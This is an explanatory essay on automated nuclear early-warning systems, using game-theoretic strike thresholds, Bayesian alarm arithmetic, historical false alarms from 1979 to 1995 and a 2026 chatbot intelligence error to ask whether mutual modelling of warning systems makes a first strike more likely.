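# Automated early-warning systems that model each other, and the incentive to strike first

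## The question and the concepts it needs

An early-warning system is the set of sensors, software and people that detects a possible attack and reports how likely it is. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have one and are in a crisis. A's software uses radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages to estimate the chance that B is about to attack. B is more likely to attack if it fears being attacked, so A's software also estimates what B's software is reporting about A. B's software does the same, so each side's estimate depends partly on the other's. Does this make a first strike more likely, and under what conditions?

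The worry that mutual fear could lead to a first strike is older than the software. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether small initial probabilities of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear the other's fear. Machines might now do more of the work of estimating those probabilities. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the US system already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, though human operators still interpret the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Software that also models the rival's software would be a further step and is still hypothetical.

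The loop may increase or reduce the danger in a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could speed up escalation spirals and overload leaders with information in a crisis. But if B's system reports nothing unusual and A's system infers this correctly, A has one less reason to worry that B is nervous. Better software may also filter out false alarms before they frighten anyone. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their argument of two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Whether the loop raises or lowers the danger is an open question, and the answer probably depends on what each side stands to lose by waiting and on how well each can tell what the other has seen.

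### Preemption, preventive war and weapons that fire themselves

A state preempts when it strikes first because it believes its rival is about to strike. It wages preventive war when it attacks because it thinks a later war would go worse for it than a war now, even if no attack is imminent. A leader may have both motives at once. Early warning bears directly on preemption because the system estimates whether an attack is imminent. If a flawless system reported no imminent attack, the state would have no reason to preempt, but its case for preventive war would be unchanged.

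Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any weapon lands. It is hard to classify because its planners intend it as retaliation, but it is a first strike if the report is false.

A warning system also differs from a weapon that fires itself. The nearest historical case is the Soviet system Dead Hand, or Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not establish a communications link with the high leadership, automatically delegated launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. So a person still held launch authority, and the system's purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about automation as a tool of coercion. They ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general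 public, in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Moscow had automated it.

Letting machines launch weapons is a separate danger from the incentive to strike first. A warning system produces a report, which a person reads before deciding what to do. The incentive affects that person's decision, so it can arise even when no machine can launch a weapon.

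### Beliefs about beliefs

A's estimate of whether B will attack is a first-order belief. A's estimate of what B believes is a higher-order belief. It is second-order if it concerns what B thinks A will do, and third-order if it concerns what B thinks A thinks B will do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which everyone's first-order beliefs are correct but their second-order beliefs may all be wrong. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter told her he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. They call the earlier condition,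 in which everyone knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know, mutual knowledge.

Two governments can easily be in the same position as the students before the remark. Each may have privately and correctly concluded that the other does not want a war, but not know whether the other has concluded the same about it.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote the orders of belief as a series of probabilities. For side A, the first is the probability that side B "really" prefers to attack, the second is the probability that B thinks A really prefers to attack, and the third is the probability that B thinks A thinks B really prefers to attack. Each term needs its own estimate, so a player can extend the series only as far as time and intellectual stamina allow. Software could extend it further than a human duty officer could, but its tenth-order estimates might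 not be worth anything, since each would still need some evidence behind it.

### The payoffs and the strike threshold

Whether a belief about the rival is strong enough to justify an attack depends on what each outcome is worth. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model the choice as a game in which each side either stays peaceful or attacks. A state's payoff is V if peace continues, F if it strikes first, W if both attack at once, and S if the rival strikes first. The game repeats until somebody attacks, so V includes the value of all future peace. If each period of peace is worth π and the state discounts the next period by a factor δ, then V = π/(1−δ).

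The assumed ordering is F > W > S, meaning that surprising the rival is better than a simultaneous exchange, which is better than being surprised. In the interesting case, V also exceeds F, so even a successful first strike is worse than no war. The table gives A's payoffs, with numbers for a running example. B's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | V = 0 | S = −100 |
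| **A strikes** | F = −20 | W = −60 |

The four numbers are invented, and their units are arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all of them, or doubling them all, would not change any of the results below.

Let q be the probability, in A's eyes, that B is about to strike. If A waits, it gets V with probability 1−q and S with probability q. If A strikes, it gets F with probability 1−q and W with probability q. Striking therefore pays better when

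(1−q)F + qW > (1−q)V + qS.

Collecting the terms in q on one side gives

q(W−S) > (1−q)(V−F),

and solving for q gives the strike threshold, the probability of attack above which striking first pays better than waiting:

**q\* = (V−F) / [(V−F) + (W−S)].**

In the running example V−F is 20 and W−S is 40, so q\* = 20/60 = 1/3. At that probability A expects −33.3 from either choice. At 10 per cent, waiting is clearly better (−10 against −24). At 50 per cent, striking is better (−40 against −50), so a leader who had no idea what B would do, and therefore put the probability at 50 per cent, would attack.

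Schelling gave the same condition as odds in a footnote, where the critical value of q/(1−q) is (V−F)/(W−S). He read V−F as the loss from mistakenly attacking and W−S as the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. Here the second loss is twice the first, so A should strike at odds of only one to two.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on US nuclear strategy, reached a similar formula at about the same time. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) calls the threshold the "critical risk". Its table of choices gives striking first the same payoff whether or not the rival is about to strike. This amounts to setting W equal to F, so the threshold becomes (V−F)/(V−S). With the running numbers for V, F and S, that is 20/100, or 1/5. On this arithmetic, a leader who thinks striking first works just as well against a rival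 already preparing to fire should be quicker to strike than one who expects a simultaneous exchange. Ellsberg was concerned about low thresholds in general, because they can make a strike look rational on very ambiguous evidence, which any warning system produces from time to time.

Events can also move the threshold. Ellsberg listed things that could lower the value of continued peace, among them losses in a limited war, a shift in alliances and uprisings at home. If a crisis goes badly for A and V drops from 0 to −10, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5, although nothing about the weapons has changed. If V drops below −20, A does better by attacking even if B is certain to wait, so A has a reason to attack that doesn't depend on fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, F−V, the predatory incentive, and the gain from attacking an aggressive one, W−S,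 the preemptive incentive. Preventive war falls under the predatory incentive, since a state that expects to decline puts a low value on continued peace. In the running example, where V is 0, the predatory incentive is −20 and the preemptive incentive is +40, so fear is the only motive to attack.

Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He also noted that a state may strike even when the calculation is against striking, because it acts impulsively or because subordinates act without authority.

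### Why the best outcome is fragile

Peace is the best outcome for both states in this game, and both can know it. A does best to wait if B is certain to wait, but if B is certain to strike, A does best to strike too, because it then gets −60 instead of −100. Both waiting and both striking are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own action alone. Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that both striking remains an equilibrium no matter how valuable peace is.

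Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, class this as a coordination game and call it by its traditional name, the security dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so peace needs some outside support. In the security dilemma, peace can last without that support if each side is confident enough in the other. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that when the payoffs are common knowledge, peace is sustainable as long as V is at least F. W and S do not matter in that case, because neither side has to fear a surprise attack while at peace.

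That confidence also depends on higher-order beliefs. Suppose A is quite certain that B prefers peace but does not know what B's screens are showing. If A puts a 40 per cent chance on B's system having reported a danger above one third, and expects B to act on such a report, then A faces at least a 40 per cent chance of attack. Waiting is worth −40 and striking −36, so A strikes, even though it never doubted B's preference for peace. Schelling's argument about mutual fear and the later theory of global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a slight private error, both concern how far such reasoning can go.

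### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

The danger so far has come from estimates that are too high, but estimates can also be too low. Schelling gave the example of a warning system that may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or an attacking plane for a seagull. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, stricter criteria against one generally mean looser criteria against the other.

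In the running example, both errors lower A's expected payoff. If the true chance of attack is 10 per cent and A's system estimates it at 50, A strikes and loses 14 points of expected payoff. If the true chance is 50 per cent and the system estimates it at 10, A waits and loses 10 points. A remedy that only lowered every estimate would reduce the first kind of loss but increase the second. It might also tempt a rival to attack in the hope of going unnoticed.

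These losses are A's alone, and A's threshold does not include B's. The two sides' payoffs add up to −120 in every kind of war in the table, whoever starts it. If A preempts a real attack, A gains 40 and B loses 40, but preempting an attack that was not coming lowers the total from 0 to −120. A government deciding for itself will still count the 40 it gains, so the analysis has to include the possibility of missing a real attack.

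It is unclear whether software would reduce either error. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi thinks AI may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat is harder because it requires an understanding of the political and military context that an AI system may lack.

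## How a warning becomes a probability of attack

Satellites detect heat and radars detect echoes, but no sensor measures the chance that a rival is about to attack. A chain of machines and people has to turn these signals into an estimate of that chance that a leader can act on, and errors can enter at any point.

### From the sensor to the president

After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) detailed the steps between a missile launch and a warning reaching the president in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Much of the equipment has changed since, but any warning system has to carry out roughly the same steps.

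Infrared satellites are the first to detect a launch, by picking up the heat of the burning rocket motor. The system compares this heat with the signatures of Soviet missiles seen before. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so the operators need enough sensitivity to catch every launch without getting too many irrelevant detections. Ground radars follow within minutes for missiles from submarines, and several minutes later for intercontinental missiles. A radar tracks the object itself, so it is unlikely to produce a false alarm for the same reason a satellite does. Engineers call this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology".

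Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined the data and passed the results to three other command posts. Two of these were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so a duty officer could compare NORAD's results with data straight from the sensors.

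Officers assessed warnings in conference calls. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" whenever the data were ambiguous. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and started the first steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 more to evaluate possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences.

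All of this has to happen within the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and can be much less for one fired from a submarine. The president gets only part of that time. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, put the time for ordering retaliation at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

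### What software does at the end of 2026

In the US chain, software already helps with detection and tracking, while people interpret the results. The Pentagon's planned change is mostly to how sources are combined. According to Agahi, software could also match the infrared signature of a suspected launch against past launches, which would refine what the satellites were doing in 1980, and search sensor readings for the patterns that faulty equipment produces.

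Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thought indirect use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". The line between direct and indirect use is blurred, though, because Shanahan counts "situation monitoring", which includes assessing information on forces and world events, as a function of nuclear command. Software that combines missile-warning data seems to fall within that function or very close to it.

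Official statements mostly concern the decision to launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover early warning, but as Shanahan notes, the paper does not mention AI.

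Russia was not a party to either text. These statements also don't show how much of the warning chain Chinese or Russian software already performs, or whether any government's software estimates what a rival's software is reporting. A system like A's, which makes such an estimate and then gives it to a person, would be compatible with the Biden–Xi agreement.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose A's system raises an alarm. How likely is it that B is attacking? The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability of an attack in a given hour, as A saw it before the alarm. This is called the prior. Let d be the probability that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, and f the probability that it raises one if there isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

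**q = dp / [dp + f(1−p)].**

The numerator is the chance of a true alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm. Suppose d is 99 per cent and f is 1 in 10,000, or slightly less than one false alarm a year.

If the prior is one in a million, q is about 1 per cent. In 100 million such hours there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,100 alarms would be real. If the prior is one in a thousand, there would be 100,000 attacks in the same number of hours. The system would detect 99,000 of them and still raise only about 10,000 false alarms, so q is about 91 per cent.

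A's strike threshold in the running example is a 1/3 probability of attack. When an alarm puts the probability at 1 per cent, waiting is worth about −1 to A and striking about −20, so A should wait. When an alarm puts it at 91 per cent, waiting is worth −91 and striking −56, so A should strike, even though the sensor readings may be identical in the two cases.

The rule is simpler in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by d/f, which here is 9,900. The threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of one to two, so a single alarm makes striking the better option whenever the prior probability of attack is above roughly 1 in 20,000, which is very low for a crisis between nuclear powers.

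A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a radar scans a few minutes later, and that it detects an attack 99 per cent of the time when there is one and reports an attack 1 per cent of the time when there is none.

| What A has seen | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, radar confirms | 50% | 99.9% |
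| Satellite alarm, radar sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

In the tense case, if A waits for the radar and it detects nothing, the probability of attack falls back below A's threshold for striking. In the calm case, two sensors in agreement raise that probability to only 50%, but this is enough to make striking A's better option.

These error rates, like the payoffs, are invented, but the record of 1979 and 1980 gives some idea of realistic ones. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about one every 3,300 hours, three times the false-alarm rate assumed above. If a real attack would have led to such a conference 99 per cent of the time, then calling one should have raised the probability of attack from one in a thousand to about 77 per cent. The 147 display conferences over possible threats came about once every 89 hours, so one of these should have raised the same prior to only 8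 per cent. On these rough figures, a leader had little reason to fear an attack until senior officers became involved.

### How beliefs about the rival enter

The probability p is how likely A thought an attack by B was before the alarm. It depends on whether B wants a war, how the crisis is going and how frightened B is, not on the hardware.

Suppose A is sure that B prefers peace and would attack only out of fear. Then p is roughly the chance that B's system has just reported a danger above B's threshold and that B will act on the report. If A's software infers that B's system is reporting no danger, p might be one in a million. If it instead puts p at one in a thousand because B may have had a bad reading, an alarm that would have implied a 1 per cent chance of attack now implies a 91 per cent chance. Modelling a rival's system can therefore change the probability of attack that every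 later alarm implies, even when the sensors stay the same.

This can also cause errors. Suppose A's software has already allowed for the tension when it reports a 91 per cent probability of attack. A leader who then raises the figure because relations are terrible has counted the same tension twice. To avoid this, the leader needs to know what prior went into the estimate, and a single percentage on a screen doesn't show that.

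### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other main US command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a US General Accounting Office report, traced the alarm to test data that had got into the live warning computers. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack had moved "inexplicably" into the live display, although many accounts blame a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The computers had spread the false warning as designed. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explained that the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

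The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from their first appearance to judge with confidence that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the alarm went no further because the radar sites reported no missiles and because relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start. In the terms used above, the second sensor detected nothing and the prior was low. Wright adds that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan raised tensions within months.

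The alarms of 1980 began in a different part of the chain, the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. To keep its lines to them open, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May the false numbers lasted six seconds. On 3 June they appeared at SAC at about 2:26 a.m., showing first two missiles and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The timeline in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, shows that SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display. The false numbers returned on 6 June, and that day's alert at SAC lasted 17 minutes.

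Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of any plausible attack, and different posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own screens, which received the data by another route, showed nothing unusual. Even so, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference automatically triggered protective measures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

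The best-known story from these alarms has an uncertain date. Gates recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles on their way, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty circuit was inserting stray 2s, although this fault would not explain the figure of 250.

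Real missiles can also cause false alarms. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, and one of them could have been heading for Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, according to a White House aide's report the next day (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The sensors had worked properly, and the only doubt was where the missiles would land.

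On 26 September 1983, at a time of acute Soviet fear of an American first strike, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported the launch of one US missile and then of four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected a missile until later in its flight, so by Petrov's account it took about twenty minutes to be sure. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

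In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from a US submarine, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but it had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended within minutes, when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

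Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' output and taken no irrevocable step. GAO thought that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, objected that the same faults could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The arithmetic supports Sagan, because the safeguard depends partly on officers finding an attack implausible, and they are less likely to do so during a crisis.

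### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military made plans to intercept it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The account is based on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

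According to Lillis and Cohen, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting, and sent it out.

Nobody was assessing a missile attack, and the officials had more than a few minutes to check. But the mistake occurred when sources were combined, a step the Pentagon's planned warning software would take over. It resembles the fault of June 1980, when meaningless numbers looked serious because they arrived in the format of an attack warning. NORAD responded by changing the format of its test messages, but there is no equally simple fix for a chatbot that can write a convincing report about anything.

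Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. People eventually stopped the operation, but a person had also asked the question, accepted the answer and circulated the result. Keeping a human in the loop may therefore not help much unless that person has the time and independent evidence to check the software.

### Whether better software makes warning safer

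The case for using AI to detect equipment faults is fairly strong. Most of the US alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults that a good diagnostic program might recognise, such as random 2s that matched no sensor data. But according to Brown's memorandum, technicians installed an automatic check to block spurious data after 3 June, and it did not prevent the alarm of 6 June.

Suppose the software does work and cuts false alarms tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 per hour, without missing any more attacks. In a severe crisis, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, A would strike on an alarm from either the old or the new system, so mistaken strikes become ten times rarer. At a prior of 1 in a million, the chance of attack after an alarm rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and A still waits. At a prior of 1 in 100,000, it rises from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent, so A now strikes on alarms it would have ignored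 before, and about half of those strikes are mistakes. A still gains on average, because it also preempts some real attacks. But the two states' combined payoff falls, because a mistaken strike lowers it and preempting a real attack leaves it unchanged.

It is also doubtful that anyone could know the software was this good. No country has detected a mass nuclear attack, so the detection rate has to be estimated from tests, exercises and simulations. False alarms do occur, but mostly on ordinary days. In a crisis, the rival moves its forces, puts them on alert and perhaps jams sensors. A program that has learned from calmer times may then make more mistakes, just as the prior is rising.

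Deception could do more damage than accidents. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fabricated audio and video of leaders, and disinformation tailored to distort the indicators that analysts watch. Suppose that in any hour of a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is feeding A's system a convincing fake. If the prior probability of attack is one in a thousand, an alarm raises it to only about 9 per cent, but a program that doesn't allow for deception will still report 91 per cent.

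Shanahan also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure. In the Bayes example, somebody who hears that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks may think an alarm means a 99 per cent chance of attack, when in calm times it is 1 per cent. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped an assessment, so Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning. Some of CNN's sources thought young analysts were particularly likely to trust these tools uncritically.

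There is little evidence on over-trust in nuclear warning itself, and people can be too quick to blame AI. Many critics suspected AI after a US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people in February 2026, but former military officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were responsible. Officers could also trust warnings too little. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause them to ignore a real one.

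The officers of 1980 did not trust their screens too much, perhaps because false alarms had taught them not to. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. If a program raised a false alarm only once a decade, many duty officers would never see one in their careers, so they would have less practice in doubting its warnings, although they would also have better reason to believe them.

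## How mutual fear makes both sides readier to strike

Schelling introduced the problem of mutual fear with the example of a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first out of fear that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder knows this. The burglar knows that the householder knows it, which gives both of them a further reason to be afraid.

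One can imagine this fear growing with every round until somebody shoots. Schelling accepted that people might behave like this, if only because they vaguely sensed that the situation was explosive. The harder question was whether it could happen to two people who calculated correctly and understood their predicament.

### Schelling's models

In the first model Schelling worked through, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps because of an accident or an irrational leader, and both sides know both probabilities.

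These probabilities do not compound. If each is 20 per cent and B plans to wait, A expects 0.64 from planning to wait and 0.4 from striking. The same is true for B, so both plan to wait and fear adds nothing to the original danger. If each probability is 80 per cent, planning to wait gives 0.04 and striking gives 0.1, so both strike deliberately. Both sides switch from waiting to striking at 50 per cent. If only one side is above that level, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, strikes too. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides took turns to decide.

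In the running example, both sides switch from waiting to striking once the chance of a mistaken attack passes the strike threshold of 1/3. If each side has a known 30 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both choose to wait, but at 35 per cent both strike on purpose and war is certain.

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, called Schelling's analysis the first significant game model in the field. In Schelling's model, each side worries that the other will attack irrationally. O'Neill found this ironic because critics often complain that game theory assumes everyone is rational.

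Schelling got fear to build up gradually only by changing how the sides decide. If the householder shoots out of nervousness, a frightened burglar makes the householder more nervous and more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar further. But the two are then reacting from nerves, not choosing a strategy. A committee can behave similarly if its members have different thresholds for attacking and chance affects who turns up to vote, because the probability of a majority for attack then rises steadily with the danger.

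In Schelling's last model, the build-up returns even though each side is a single, rational decision-maker, here relying on an imperfect warning system. When the danger of attack rises, it makes sense to demand less evidence before responding, which makes a mistaken attack on a false alarm more likely. The rival then faces more danger and has reason to demand less evidence too. Each side's probability of attacking rises with the other's, and the process either settles or keeps escalating. It settles if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than one, so that an increase in one side's readiness leads, after the other side reacts, to a smaller further increase in its own.

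The right response to an alarm can depend heavily on what each side believes about its rival's rules. Suppose both sides have satellites with the error rates used above, including one false alarm in 10,000 hours. If both ignore single alarms, and the danger of attack from other causes is one in a million, an alarm means only a 1 per cent chance of attack and both are right to ignore it.

Now suppose A believes that B acts on every alarm. B's false alarms alone then create a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each hour. When A's own alarm sounds, the chance that B is attacking is therefore about 50 per cent, so A should act on alarms too, and B can reason the same way about A. Neither side has become more hostile and the sensors are the same, but a false alarm on either side now starts a war about once every 5,000 hours, or seven months.

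Schelling also considered this kind of case, in which each side understands the other's equipment but cannot see the other's instructions for reading it. The result is bad for both. If they were equally likely to attack for other reasons and had to have identical warning systems, they would do better to agree to have none. Schelling also found an exception to the build-up. If B becomes harder to surprise as it becomes more dangerous, a mistaken attack on B is worse for A, and A may respond by demanding more evidence before attacking.

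### When each side's hostility is private

In these models, both sides know the chances of an irrational attack. In most crises, though, a government knows how much it wants a war but can only guess how much its rival does. The economists Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that this uncertainty can make fear build up even without nervousness or false alarms. They modeled an arms race but thought the same reasoning could apply to starting a war.

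Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, write a side's gain from striking instead of waiting as

**h + (d−c) · Pr(rival strikes).**

Here h is the side's hostility, meaning what it gains or loses by striking a rival that waits. A side that is attacked loses d if it waited and c if it also attacked. Both sides know c and d, but each knows only its own h. A side strikes if the whole expression is positive.

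In the running example, A's h is F−V, or −20. A loses 100 if it is attacked while waiting. If it is attacked while striking, it loses 40 on top of the 20 it loses by striking at all. So d−c is 60, and A strikes if −20 + 60q is positive, which again gives a threshold of 1/3.

Suppose each side thinks the other's h is equally likely to be anywhere between −80 and 20. The fifth of this range above zero represents committed hawks, which strike even if they are sure their rival will wait. Each side therefore faces at least a 20 per cent chance of attack, which adds 60 × 0.2 = 12 to its gain from striking. Sides with h between −12 and 0, which would have waited if they had felt safe, now strike too, and the share that strikes rises to 32 per cent.

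A 32 per cent chance of attack adds 19.2 to the gain from striking, so everyone with h above −19.2 strikes, and they make up 39.2 per cent of the range. A, whose h is −20, is still barely willing to wait. In the next round A faces a 39.2 per cent chance of attack and strikes, even though it prefers peace to a successful first strike and B may well have the same preference.

The share goes on rising by smaller and smaller steps. If s is the share that strikes, each round turns s into 0.2 + 0.6s. The 0.2 is the share of committed hawks. The 0.6 is d−c divided by the width of the range, or 60/100, and it measures how strongly sides react to each other. The process ends when s = 0.2 + 0.6s, which gives

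**s = 0.2 / (1−0.6) = 0.5.**

The multiplier is 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5, so fear raises each side's chance of attacking from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. If only committed hawks struck, the chance that both sides would wait would be 64 per cent. Fear lowers it to 25 per cent, and three-fifths of the sides that strike would have preferred peace.

The result is very sensitive to the loss from being caught by surprise. If that loss were 110 instead of 100, those in two-thirds of the range would strike, and at 120 everyone would.

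### What stops the spiral

In the original example, the spiral stops at 50 per cent because some sides will not strike no matter how frightened they are. If h is below −60, a side waits even when it is certain of being attacked. Its leader may object morally to striking first, or may think its forces could retaliate just as well after an attack. These committed doves make up another fifth of the range.

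The doves start a spiral in the opposite direction. Nobody can reasonably put the chance of attack above 80 per cent, because they will wait. Even at 80 per cent, sides with h below −48 wait too, so the chance cannot be above 68 per cent, and so on.

| Round | Lowest possible share that strikes, reasoning from the hawks | Highest possible share that strikes, reasoning from the doves |
|---|---|---|
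| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 5 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% |

The two lines of reasoning meet at 50 per cent, so that is the only equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström's condition for a unique equilibrium is that a change in one side's chance of attacking changes the other's by a smaller amount. When the two sides' hostilities are independent, the probability density of h must therefore be below 1/(d−c) everywhere. Here the density is 1/100 and 1/(d−c) is 1/60, so the condition holds. If the hostilities are correlated, as when both sides see noisy signals of the same situation, the condition must also account for what each side can infer about its rival's hostility from its own.

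The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose h is equally likely to be anywhere between −57 and 3. Only 5 per cent are now committed hawks, but there are no committed doves, and the reaction is one for one. The share that strikes rises from 5 per cent to 10, then 15, and reaches 100 per cent in the twentieth round. War is certain even though this population has far fewer hawks than the first one. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, get the same result for any evenly spread population with some committed hawks and no committed doves. They trace the idea to Hobbes, who argued that a few people who enjoy conquest force everybody else to be aggressive in self-defence.

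Fear spreads this far only if there are enough sides at every level of hostility to pass it on. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their result with an earlier model by Kydd, in which states were either greedy or merely wanted security. If greedy states were rare enough in that model, the others had no reason to arm, because none of them was close enough to being greedy for a small fear to change its decision.

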